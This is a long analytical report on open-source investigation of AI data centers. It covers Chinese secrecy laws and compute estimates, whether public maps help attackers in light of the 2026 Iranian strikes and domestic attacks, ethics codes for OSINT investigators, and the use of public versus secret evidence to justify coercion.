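The Ministry of State Security has run a public account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, since 2023. *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* (Purbrick, 2025) counted 269 posts between January and early November 2025. One describes a volunteer for a biology magazine who photographed wildlife in a city for a foreign contact. When the contact asked for more detail about the area, the volunteer called the ministry's hotline and received a reward. In another, a researcher took paid consulting work from a foreigner and was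 later arrested for selling classified data.

In June 2026 the ministry warned that scattered pieces of public information can expose core secrets once someone collects and analyzes them, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026). For example, photographs of chip models and circuit board layouts at an electronics exhibition could reveal how fast a military system processes signals. A month earlier the ministry had named AI among the targets of foreign spies.

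Prosecutions make such warnings more credible. Global Times' *China’s MSS discloses typical cases involving individuals using classified military sites* (2026) reports on a man surnamed Tang who photographed military aircraft from a high-rise and posted pictures of an unreleased model. He deleted the post within ten minutes, but state security officers handed him over to prosecutors for suspected illegal acquisition of state secrets.

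### Who bears the risk

The danger falls mostly on people in China. An analyst in California who measures cooling towers on a satellite image faces little more than a visa refusal, or perhaps arrest on a later visit. If that analyst paid a student in Hohhot to photograph the same towers, the student would be working for an overseas organization, which is one of the conditions in China's definition of espionage. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned of legal risks to journalists, academics and researchers, and said Chinese laws might compel American firms' local employees to help China's intelligence services.

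For people outside China, the laws are mainly an obstacle, cutting off access to databases and to colleagues who used to explain what the records meant. Some researchers may still reach the databases by using a Chinese internet connection or asking a friend to download files, but the friend would then bear the legal risk.

### What Strider could still find

Outsiders could still see a good deal in 2025. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified 207 AI data centers owned by Chinese organizations, including two in Southeast Asia, and counted 106 as operating. It also found 318 organizations directly involved. Strider sells intelligence to companies and governments, and SCSP is a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness. They searched for facilities that Chinese sources call "intelligent computing centers" or "supercomputing centers", then collected their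 addresses, dates, computing capacity, owners and suppliers.

Strider's search missed some AI data centers. A consultancy linked to China's industry ministry had counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024. Strider found at most about four-fifths of that number, even though its search ran until March 2025. Its list would not include secret data centers or private ones that nobody called intelligent computing centers.

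The capacity figures are less reliable than the list of sites. Strider gives a total of more than 750 exaflops, or 750 quintillion operations a second, but more than half was at centers that had only been announced. Strider often couldn't tell whether a figure referred to 16-bit or 32-bit calculations, which by its own conversion can change the result by a factor of two. If the operating centers' 350 exaflops are all 16-bit, they amount to roughly 350,000 H100s. The report also gives the number of sites with a known capacity as 184 in one place and 170 in another, and its breakdown adds up to 168.

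Readers can't easily resolve such discrepancies, because some of the data is proprietary and Strider provides its sources only on request. Withholding the sources protects the records from removal, but the public then has to trust a company that makes money by warning clients about China.

Much information was still public because Chinese local governments and companies have reasons to advertise. Cities that subsidize computing want AI developers to know about it, and publicly traded suppliers want investors to know about their contracts. The operators of a center in Chengdu even promoted "smart military" services. Strider identified 49 foreign software programs in use there and 11 Chinese ones.

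### American permits and Chinese estimates

An analyst can often look up an American data center's generators in an air permit and read what the neighbors told a local newspaper. For a Chinese data center, the analyst usually has to estimate the power from satellite images, then guess which chips it uses from what the owner could have bought.

National totals are uncertain for the same reason. ChinaTalk added up the chips that China had bought, made, smuggled or rented abroad, and estimated that it had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second writer independently estimated how much computing power Chinese models would need for training and use, and arrived at nearly the same number. But ChinaTalk considered it very unlikely that the estimate was accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

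China does publish some totals. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China. Outsiders can't check the official total because it comes without a list of sites.

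The openness of American records also benefits China. CSET's *Open Source Intelligence Is Indispensable for Countering Threats* cites an estimate that China employs 100,000 analysts to follow foreign science and technology, focusing particularly on the United States.

Chinese officials defend their laws as protection against foreign intelligence gathering. When legislators revised the mapping law in 2017, one of them said many people overseas had begun collecting China's "economic, military and geological" information, according to China Daily's *Penalties rise for illegal mapping* (2017). The concern has a basis, since the CIA published recruitment videos aimed at Chinese citizens in May 2025, and Strider and SCSP urged Washington to restrict more of the companies building China's AI infrastructure. A Chinese supplier named in a report like theirs could lose access to American technology.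 That risk explains why Beijing wants to hide its supply chains, but it is a weak justification for withholding dissertations and statistical yearbooks.

Companies also keep some details of American AI projects secret. Developers often require local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a data center. A researcher at the University of Mary Washington found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities he examined. Residents may not learn who is behind a project until shortly before the vote on it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has also restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China.

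The main difference from the United States is that people who seek such information in China risk being detained, as Mintz's employees in Beijing were. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to stop the *Oregonian* from learning how much water Google's data centers used, but the reporter who had asked for the figures risked only losing the lawsuit. The city gave up after 13 months and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

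## Whether data center maps help attackers

Governments also have a security reason for keeping data centers out of view, because anything that helps a resident or researcher find a site could help someone attack it. In 2026 Iran attacked several data centers in the Gulf, and people in the United States and Europe attacked other targets connected with AI.

### The strikes in the Gulf

Before dawn on March 1, the second day of the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to an AWS statement reported by Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) calls this the first time a state had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in a military campaign.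 Two of the three groups of data centers in AWS's UAE region went offline for more than 24 hours, disrupting banks, payments and ride-hailing. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site was a target because it supported US military and intelligence operations.

On March 31 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps threatened 18 American technology companies. Two days later it claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Dubai's government denied the Oracle strike that evening, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in wars. On April 4 the government confirmed that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building. India's Tribune reported it as a minor incident with no injuries. The Modern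 War Institute at West Point later wrote that an attack had damaged an Oracle data center, but the Dubai statement is evidence only of damage to the outside of a building, which may have been an office.

In between, on April 3, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened in a video that Iran would destroy Stargate UAE if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus, near Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, the video zooms in on Google Maps to a patch of apparently empty desert, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google," then switches to a night view in which the campus is plainly visible.

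Google's picture may have been older than the buildings. The developers had not hidden the construction. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) included a construction photograph supplied by the UAE's state news agency. The National (2025) reported that the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, showed a conference a time-lapse video of the work that December. Zolfaghari's video was good propaganda, but a newspaper reader could already have known everything it revealed. Iran had not carried out the threat by April 6, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the campus as under construction on November 18.

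### Measuring what a map adds

Uplift is what an attacker can do with a map that it could not do without one. An attacker without the map still has news reports, company announcements and perhaps its own satellites, so the right comparison is

Uplift = chance of success with the map − chance of success without it

A map can make data centers much easier to find without greatly raising the chance of a successful attack, because an attacker must also manage to damage the site. In an invented example, a state might find the right site 95 percent of the time without a map and 99 percent with one, and damage half the sites it finds. The map then raises its chance of success from 47.5 to 49.5 percent, or two percentage points. A lone attacker might find the site 60 percent of the time without the map and 95 percent with it, but damage only 2 percent of the sites found. The map helps this attacker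 much more with the search, but raises the chance of success by only 0.7 points. The total risk also depends on the number of attackers, and a country might have many potential lone attackers and only one hostile neighbor.

Most locations on data center maps were already public, since Epoch AI starts from announcements and news. Its database lets readers compare the sites and see which is largest and who probably uses it. China's secrecy law treats combining public information in this way as a risk in itself. The concern is reasonable, even if the law goes too far, because an attacker who wanted to hurt a particular AI developer would find a ranked list more useful than separate press releases.

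### States with satellites, and states that buy pictures

Iran could find large buildings in the Gulf without an American map. CJR reported in May that there was no evidence Iranian forces had used pictures from any US satellite vendor, and that Iran had its own satellite data. News organizations had also reported that Iran got targeting data from Russia and imagery from China. Evan Hill, who worked on the *Washington Post*'s study of damage to American bases, concluded from Iran's pictures that the country's own targeting was "quite good".

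The lack of evidence is inconclusive, because outsiders might never learn that Iran had bought a picture through a reseller, and anyone can look at a free website without leaving a trace that a journalist could find. However, Epoch's database would have been a poor guide to the AWS sites, because it mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Amazon opened its Bahrain cloud region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022.

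A satellite picture doesn't show who owns a building, so even a well-equipped state might benefit from a map's labels. Ownership mattered to Iran, which threatened companies with American shareholders. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found in March that Iran had expanded its target list to 29 technology facilities in four countries, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). How Iran compiled the list is not public. It could have used a directory of data centers, but it could also have used its spies or the locations that cloud companies advertise.

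A state without satellites can buy satellite images, or even a satellite. On May 8 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for providing satellite imagery to Iran. The *Financial Times* found that one of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Another, MizarVision, had openly published images of US military activity during the war. A data center map would mainly save such a buyer time and money, because the buyer could order an image of a known site instead of searching a whole district.

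MizarVision's images are the closest case to a public map helping a state at war, but they showed military forces, which move. A state that has no picture of where an aircraft stood this morning may be unable to get one tomorrow, but it can find a data center in last year's pictures.

### Groups and lone attackers

Organized groups have mostly chosen sites that local people could already see. In July, members of the environmental movement Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with an acid mixture at a Microsoft data center under construction in Amsterdam, according to ServerNews' *Экоактивисты забросали кислотными «бомбочками» строящийся ЦОД Microsoft в Нидерландах* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reports that Dutch police also seized break-in tools. Activists who live near a construction site don't need a map to find it,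 but a map might help a group choosing between countries or looking for a particular company's sites.

Other groups that oppose technology have attacked the electricity supply without needing a map of data centers. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes how a German group cut power to thousands of people in Berlin early in 2026, and how an anarchist cell allegedly caused an outage at arms factories in France in April.

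The clearest case of a lone attacker is in Mesa, Arizona. Prosecutors allege that on June 21 a 23-year-old man entered a fenced electrical substation that supplies a data center and caused an explosion while trying to place a homemade bomb. He burned himself and called 911. The damage came to nearly $148,000 (Rossmann, 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*). A grand jury indicted him in November (Rossmann, 2026; Corrado, 2026, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). Neither account mentions a map or gives a motive, so it isn't clear that the data center was the intended target.

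Several of the year's attacks were on people, and a data center map doesn't help an attacker find someone's house. On April 6 someone fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. That month prosecutors also charged a man with throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In September protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti urging people to burn data centers (Wilkins 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

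Insiders gain even less from a map, since they already know the site. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders, though a breach can be a theft as well as an attack. It also describes Americans as more likely than foreign agents to physically attack a U.S. data center. Companies and police are taking the threat seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that the FBI has increased its contact with data center owners.

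None of these reports shows that an attacker used a public data center map. But the reports are short, some of the cases have not reached trial, and Lubrano points out that nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks. The available evidence therefore doesn't rule out that maps have played a part.

### Location, layout, status and damage

A map can contain several kinds of information, and an attacker may already have some of them.

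| Information | How long it stays useful to an attacker | Where else an attacker might get it | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Years | Announcements, permits, a visit | Residents, water and power planners, treaty monitors |
| Layout | Years, unless the owner rebuilds | Recent images, if the attacker can interpret them | Analysts checking power estimates, regulators checking permits |
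| Current status | Weeks or months | Developers' progress reports, recent images | Residents, researchers tracking compute |
| Damage after a strike | Hours to weeks | Outages, the operator's statements, a state's own satellites | Customers, journalists, investigators |

A map could help a lone attacker most by showing a data center's layout. A government has analysts who can interpret a satellite photograph, while an untrained person may see only gray boxes. Epoch AI's satellite viewer labels different types of structure, so readers can identify them without training. The labels also let other analysts check Epoch AI's estimates.

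Whether a site is worth attacking depends partly on whether it is finished and running. Epoch's viewer has shown two partly constructed buildings at Stargate UAE and no computing power in operation. An attacker who wanted to interrupt a training run would learn that none was under way there, but one who wanted to delay the project might see an opportunity.

After a strike, an attacker wants to know how much damage it did so it can decide whether to strike again. AWS itself published some of that information after Iran's drone strikes. Nearly 36 hours after first reporting disruption, it said on its public status page that the strikes had caused structural damage and cut power, and that firefighting had caused water damage, according to The Stack. Customers needed to know this to decide whether to move their data. A satellite image would have shown the extent of the damage in more detail,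 but withholding it could not have hidden from Iran that its drones had worked.

### What the safeguards would cost

Publishers could delay what they release. This works for pictures of damage, which lose much of their military value in days or weeks, but it gives little protection to a site whose location won't change for 20 years. Even a short delay can harm residents. If the people who photographed xAI's turbines in Memphis had waited six months to publish, the county would have granted the company its permit before seeing the pictures. Planet's restrictions during the Iran war caused similar problems for journalists.

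Coarser coordinates protect small sites better than large ones. Rounding a latitude to two decimal places moves a point north or south by at most about 560 meters. In a city, that could leave an attacker with hundreds of buildings to choose from, but Stargate UAE covers about 19 square kilometers, so the point might still be inside the campus. Rounding to one decimal place could move the point more than five kilometers, but Epoch's researchers found Amazon's Mississippi sites when they knew only the county. Coarser coordinates would matter little to residents, who know where their local data center is, but could make it much harder for a planner to work out which river basin supplies it.

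Some maps are already this imprecise by accident. *Everything Routes Through a Data Center* (Quirk, 2026) describes a free map of 18,110 data centers assembled from commercial listings, on which many points mark only a city, or even the middle of a country. Quirk warns that anyone who identifies a dot as a particular building is probably wrong. The imprecision makes the map less useful to attackers, but one who ignored the warning might hit the wrong building. A publisher who rounds coordinates should therefore say so and draw an area instead of a dot.

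Leaving out equipment labels seems the best compromise for the largest sites. A publisher could still give the estimated total power, the estimation method and the number of cooling units, and show the labeled picture to reviewers who ask for it. Fewer people would then check the estimate, which matters because the public can't tell whether the reviewers were careful. Residents disputing a permit would need an exception, since their case may depend on identifying a particular machine.

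Blurring is the crudest of these measures. It removes everything a resident or treaty monitor might want to see, and it can reveal the location it is meant to hide, as the blank areas on Baidu's maps did in Xinjiang. It also fails if another company sells a clear image.

Publishers can also restrict who sees the details. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* gives the campus's location only as near Abu Dhabi, because the company now reserves exact locations in parts of the Middle East for subscribers. But Epoch publishes a satellite view of the same campus for free. A subscription might deter a lone attacker who doesn't want to leave a payment record, but a state could subscribe through a front company. Quirk dropped a rule requiring users to ask permission, because the people who asked, such as a ratings agency studying water and heat stress, were the honest ones. That rule was unusually weak,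 since anyone could download the files without asking.

If states used satellite images to help verify AI agreements, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests, inspectors would need exact locations and dated images, including old ones. A publisher could give inspectors a full map and the public a less detailed one. Countries with their own satellites would lose little, but smaller countries and independent researchers would have to trust the inspectors' account.

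### Whether visibility can protect a site

Publishing information might also prevent some attacks. A government that knows only that its rival is building something huge may assume the worst and act on it. In 1961 satellite photographs helped convince American officials that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, far fewer than many had feared. Public estimates of compute could similarly reassure states without good satellites. Epoch's figures for Huawei's Horinger site, for example, make it hard to believe that the site rivals the largest American ones.

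This helps only if the truth is reassuring. Epoch projects that Stargate UAE will have about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now. A rival that feared falling behind might take that as a reason to act before the campus opens, and some strategists have already proposed sabotaging AI projects. A map also couldn't have refuted Iran's claim about the Bahrain site, because a photograph doesn't show whose data is on the servers.

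Visibility is more useful for exposing false claims. Iran announced that it had hit an Oracle data center, and Dubai denied it. A new satellite image could have shown whether a large building had burned, though probably not whether debris had chipped its front. Without one, people had only the statements of two governments that each had a reason to mislead them. A state that can exaggerate its successes without being caught may also be tempted to threaten more.

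Domestic attackers are more likely to act out of anger than from a mistaken estimate of a rival's strength. The Counter Extremism Project recommends open approval processes, disclosure of energy and water use, and real opportunities to appeal, because it believes people who feel shut out are easier to radicalize. That reasoning is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether disclosure reduces violence. Open proceedings also reveal which officials support a project, and their homes may be much less protected than a data center.

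## Professional standards for open-source investigators

An analyst who has identified a data center can usually decide alone whether to publish its location. Unlike doctors and lawyers, open-source investigators don't need a license that they could lose for misconduct, and no disciplinary body oversees them. Several groups have written standards for them, but mostly for work on war crimes, nuclear weapons or news reporting rather than AI.

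### The main codes

The most detailed standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, for people who investigate international crimes and human rights violations. Its 14 principles, which include accuracy, preservation and independence, are meant to help findings withstand scrutiny in court. OHCHR issued the final edition in 2022, with versions in Spanish and French. In May 2026 Thailand's National Human Rights Commission held a staff training session on the protocol.

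Open Nuclear Network's *The Gray Spectrum* (2020) is closer to AI monitoring, because it concerns analysts who study nuclear programs in satellite images. It came out of a 2019 workshop the network ran with the Stanley Center, an American nonprofit. It argues for having a code of ethics and lists questions to work through, such as who could be harmed and which option best respects people's rights. As models, it reprints the code of the Society of Professional Journalists and a 2003 code for people who work with geographic data.

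Two workbooks followed. *Setting Your Moral Compass* (Hanham, 2022) turns interviews with 25 analysts into practice cases, and a guide by The Engine Room (2022) gives priority to the most marginalized people an investigation might affect. The newest proposal is a draft for journalists by the reporter Gisela Pérez de Acha, in PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026). She thinks the Berkeley Protocol reads like a law and is of little use to a reporter on deadline.

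Investigators have to follow these codes only if an employer requires it. Open Nuclear Network planned to make its own code a condition of employment. The Society of Professional Journalists notes that the First Amendment prevents its code from being legally enforceable. Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, contrasts public analysts, who work mostly in the open but have no clear lines of accountability, with government intelligence analysts, who work in secret but know to whom they answer.

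Laws on hacking, privacy and defamation still apply to open-source investigators. Satellite companies also vet their customers, as *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* points out, so a careless analyst could lose access to images. This vetting by private companies is the closest thing the field has to licensing.

### From collection to correction

An investigator's first duty is to collect evidence lawfully. The Berkeley Protocol's definition of open-source information excludes anything obtained through unauthorized access. The definition covers a satellite image of a site that anyone can buy, but not a conversation with the site's electrician, even if the conversation is legal. Leaked files are harder to classify, and Ashdown notes that some organizations use them while others forbid their use.

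Journalists often may not misrepresent who they are, while human rights researchers may use false online identities for protection, according to *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*. A human rights researcher might therefore read, under an invented name, a chip broker's posts when a reporter could not do the same.

Under the Berkeley Protocol, investigators should collect only what they need for a stated purpose. Pérez de Acha would drop this rule for journalists and ask only whether material is relevant to the story. The difference hardly matters for pictures of cooling towers, but the stricter rule is safer for files on named AI researchers.

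Investigators should then preserve the originals, because owners and platforms delete things. For a data center, they should keep the image file as the seller delivered it, its date and catalogue number, and a copy of every permit. Courts may also want a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the evidence. Pérez de Acha considers that unreasonable to ask of a reporter, but she still expects careful archiving.

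The protocol calls for investigators to keep several working hypotheses during the analysis. For example, an unexplained building with large fans might be an AI data center, a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine. Ashdown warns against fitting all the information into one coherent picture before judging each piece separately.

The protocol also tells investigators to admit weaknesses in their data and not to overstate their conclusions. For example, an analyst could give a range for a site's power and state separately how likely the site is to be for AI, since a precise power estimate can make a doubtful identification look solid.

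Once an investigator reaches a finding, somebody else should try to find mistakes in it. In the Stanley Center's *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (2020), Open Nuclear Network described plans for internal peer review, outside consultation and red teaming, in which colleagues argue against a finding. Reviewers of a satellite image should probably see it first without the analyst's labels, which might lead them to repeat any misidentification.

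The journalists' code requires reporters to seek a response from the people they write about. The Berkeley Protocol does not cover such conversations. Contacting the subject can prevent an embarrassing error, but, as the case of the Moonshot loan records showed, investigators should preserve the evidence first.

Both the protocol and the journalists' code require investigators to correct errors after publication. Coverage of an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023 shows why. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes* recounts that some early reports cited Gaza's health ministry, which blamed an Israeli strike. Visual investigators at major newsrooms and independent groups then published findings that sometimes contradicted each other, and amendments and editors' notes followed. A correction usually reaches fewer people than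 the original error. Similarly, people may still be using last month's figures from a database, so its publisher should date each version and list what has changed.

### Fake images and AI-assisted search

The cover of the 2020 Berkeley Protocol is a deepfake satellite image. Such images are now part of wartime propaganda. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" images of an American radar in Qatar that Iran had supposedly destroyed. Researchers found that the "after" image was an AI-altered Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain (Chopra, 2026, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*).

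AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* describes two clues that an "after" picture of damage to a base in Bahrain was fake. Google's detection tool found a hidden watermark that Google's AI software adds, and the picture contained buildings that were missing from the "before" one. But genuine satellite images showed that the base had been damaged, so a fake picture of an event is not evidence that the event didn't happen.

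Detection software can also be wrong. DW used a tool that rated another war image as likely AI-generated with 73 percent confidence, but cautioned that such tools produce false positives. People also mistake real images for fakes. PolitiFact found that an X account had dismissed a genuine *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran as AI-generated. A watermark is stronger evidence of a fake than a detector's score, but a picture without one may still be fake, because the software that made it may not add one.

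It is safer to establish where a satellite image came from. An analyst can buy it directly from the satellite company and compare it with another company's image of the same place. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St. Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake forest, but other companies' images showed the buildings. A free Sentinel-2 image could confirm that a data center hall exists but not that it has cooling fans, so this comparison would not reveal that someone had added fans to a picture of a real warehouse.

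Comparison gets harder when companies withhold images, as they did during the Iran war. The Decoder reports that fake open-source analyst accounts have also been spreading AI-generated pictures. Giancarlo Fiorella argues that the core verification methods still work, but that investigators now have more to check and need more evidence before they publish. Malachy Browne, who helped build the *New York Times*' visual investigations team, is more pessimistic, predicting in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations* that visual verification will become "extremely challenging."

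AI-assisted search needs different checks. Epoch AI, for example, uses AI tools to find permits. Such a tool could misread a generator's capacity or cite a document that doesn't exist, so the analyst has to open and save the original. Agreement between two AI systems may not be independent confirmation, because both may have read the same web page. Under the Berkeley Protocol, investigators must record the tools they use, and either they or the tools' developers must be able to explain them in court. This is difficult with a large language model, because its developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

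### A site near a town at war

Suppose an analyst finds a building on the edge of a town of 20,000 people and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it is an AI data center. If it isn't, it is probably a cryptocurrency mine. The country is at war, its enemy has already attacked data centers, and the government has never declared the site.

| Choice | Who might benefit | Who might suffer |
|---|---|---|
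| Publish the location at once | Residents who want to leave or object; states that want to know what the country is building | Residents and staff, if the enemy attacks; people at an innocent building, if the analyst is wrong |
| Delay | People at the site, if a better image clears it | Residents who don't know they live beside a possible target |
| Tell an international body privately | Residents, if it can press the government to protect them; states that want an inspection | Residents and staff, if someone leaks the location |
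| Stay silent | People near the site, if nobody else finds it | Residents who don't know the risk; states that rely on the government's declarations |

The codes give different guidance. Under the geographic data code, professionals should make findings widely available, which favors publishing, but they should also consider the consequences. The journalists' code requires them to weigh the public's need for information against the harm, but doesn't specify how much harm is too much. Pérez de Acha would treat the satellite evidence as a lead and hold the story until someone had confirmed it on the ground, but in a country at war, a local person who went to look might be arrested as a spy.

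The Berkeley Protocol includes protections for people an investigation might endanger, but it covers investigations into violations of international law, and an undeclared data center may not violate any. The questions in *The Gray Spectrum* can lead to conflicting answers. Keeping the data center's location secret might do the least harm, but residents arguably have a right to know what is next to their homes.

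None of the codes names an international body to report to, and no AI treaty has created an inspectorate required to investigate and keep the location confidential. *The Gray Spectrum* describes an analyst who faced a similar choice after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. She had a satellite image showing that the damage at the Fukushima nuclear plant was much worse than the official evacuation zone implied. With four hours to decide, she sent it to contacts in several governments and nongovernmental organizations instead of publishing it. That was a reasonable compromise in a natural disaster, but in a war one of those governments might pass the location to the enemy.

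Hanham emphasizes that analysts have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as waiting, releasing part of a finding, or sharing it with a limited audience or an experienced journalist. In this case, the analyst should get a second image and an outside review before publishing anything. If the finding holds up, the analyst could report that the country probably has an undeclared site of roughly that size, without giving the location or any pictures that would reveal it. Publishing immediately would carry a 30 percent chance of directing an enemy to a building that has nothing to do with AI, and a correction might not reach the enemy in time. Good evidence of an imminent attack would change this recommendation, because a warning might save lives.

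### What investigators actually do

The best evidence on practice dates back to the summer of 2020, when researchers interviewed 20 analysts and eight journalists for the Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022). The analysts overwhelmingly said they did not use an ethical framework, though some followed their own organization's rules. Most interviewees had their work reviewed before publication, but the reviews mainly covered accuracy and legal questions. Many also felt pressure to publish first.

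Even when a finding is accurate, investigators still have to decide whether to publish it. One analyst found what looked like an undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear activities and checked with official contacts, who clearly wanted the report held back. The analyst published anyway, and inspectors later got access to the site. Another analyst, tracking a terrorist group in Africa, accidentally discovered a military operation by the United States and its allies. A contact asked the analyst to keep quiet about it, and the analyst agreed.

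Both decisions are defensible, but checking with officials favors governments that analysts already know. An analyst in Washington can call someone about an American operation but probably has nobody to call about an Iranian one. None of the codes deals well with this imbalance.

Training has improved a little since then. In July 2025 the Stanley Center taught ethics at a week-long course for more than two dozen new nuclear analysts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*. But it is uncertain whether such courses or codes change behavior, and *The Gray Spectrum* acknowledges there is little evidence that codes improve ethical practice.

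### Who could meet a formal standard

Some practitioners want open-source investigation to be a more clearly defined profession. Federal News Network's *Open-source intelligence professionalism* proposes the term "Pro-SINT" to separate professionals from everyone else. Some participants at the 2023 Princeton workshop on societal verification thought a more formal institution might attract state funding, which the field badly needs. Others argued that people with diverse methods and motives make discoveries that a regulated profession would miss.

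Formal standards would be harder for some investigators to meet than others. A large newspaper can pay for lawyers, secure archives and ethics staff, while the freelancers in the Stanley Center's interviews had no such support. The 2025 course took place in Washington, and its participants came from across the United States. If satellite companies or publishers began to require such training, a careful analyst in Nairobi or Dhaka might lose access to images. For this reason, *The Gray Spectrum* warns against a code that becomes "top-down or elitist".

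Credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. Residents were the first to notice xAI's turbines in Memphis, while a Georgetown professor overestimated how many nuclear warheads China had. Requiring investigators to publish their sources, state their confidence and correct their errors would make such mistakes easier to catch, and amateurs could meet these standards as well as professors could.

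## Public evidence and secret intelligence as grounds for coercion

Open-source investigators have codes that list what to check before they publish, but governments have no comparable code for how good their evidence should be before they act. A state that objects to another country's AI project could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or bomb it. Unless it acts covertly, it will have to persuade others that the project is dangerous, and its best evidence is often secret.

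### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, explain why states often withhold evidence that would help their case. Disclosure can bring "incrimination benefits", because other states may then help punish the violator, and "adaptation costs", because the people under surveillance learn to hide better. A state faces a dilemma only when both are present. For example, when Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, it alerted Serbian leaders, who could then destroy mass graves and scatter the evidence. Leaving out the sensitive details seldom helps, because states have reasons to lie and a claim without details is hard to believe.

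Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organization that can keep secrets. A state shows its evidence to the organization's staff, who check it and publish only their conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked this way, and American intelligence helped it to indict Slobodan Milošević. But states choose what to hand over, so they can direct scrutiny at rivals and away from friends.

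A government can also protect its secret sources by citing public evidence. If its spy satellite has found a data center, it can point to a commercial image of the same building and reveal nothing about the satellite. But the building's owner can still adapt, and outside analysts then lose a source of evidence, much as Chinese procurement notices disappeared after American researchers had used them. Public evidence can also mislead, especially through intelligence laundering, which makes a government's own claim look like independent confirmation.

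### Aluminum tubes for Iraq

In 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes made in China, and Jordan seized the first shipment. United Nations sanctions made the purchase illegal whatever the tubes were for. The CIA believed Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges to enrich uranium. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, a CIA document from that June stated that the tubes' dimensions matched those of the Zippe centrifuge, a 1950s design.

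*Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) compares the tubes with their possible uses. Albright had worked with the inspectors in Iraq and took part in the dispute, so he was not neutral, but the measurements are easy to judge.

| Item | Length | Outer diameter | Wall thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq tried to buy, 2000–2002 | 900 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Tubes Iraq bought for rockets in the 1980s | 900 mm, cut to 868 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
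| Italian Medusa rocket that Iraq was copying | 868 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Zippe centrifuge rotor closest in diameter | Under 400 mm | 76 mm | 1 mm |
| Steel rotor Iraq had developed before 1991 | 620 mm | About 146 mm | 0.35 mm |

To make centrifuges from the tubes, Iraq would have had to cut each one to less than half its length, shave off most of the wall, and give up better designs it had already tested. The inspectors knew Iraq had declared 160,000 identical tubes for rockets. In January 2003, a CIA analyst briefed them using a table in which he compared the tubes with centrifuges but left out the rocket, although he had its dimensions.

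The CIA also argued that the tubes were too strong and too precisely made for rockets. But an American rocket, the Hydra 70, used the same alloy, and the Iraqi who had set the tolerances told inspectors that he wanted to keep rockets from sticking in their launchers. No one had detected Iraq buying the other parts it would have needed for centrifuges, such as the 50,000 end caps required for a plant with 25,000 centrifuges, the CIA's figure. The tube order was not very secret either, since the Australian supplier said his company had found it on an aluminum industry website.

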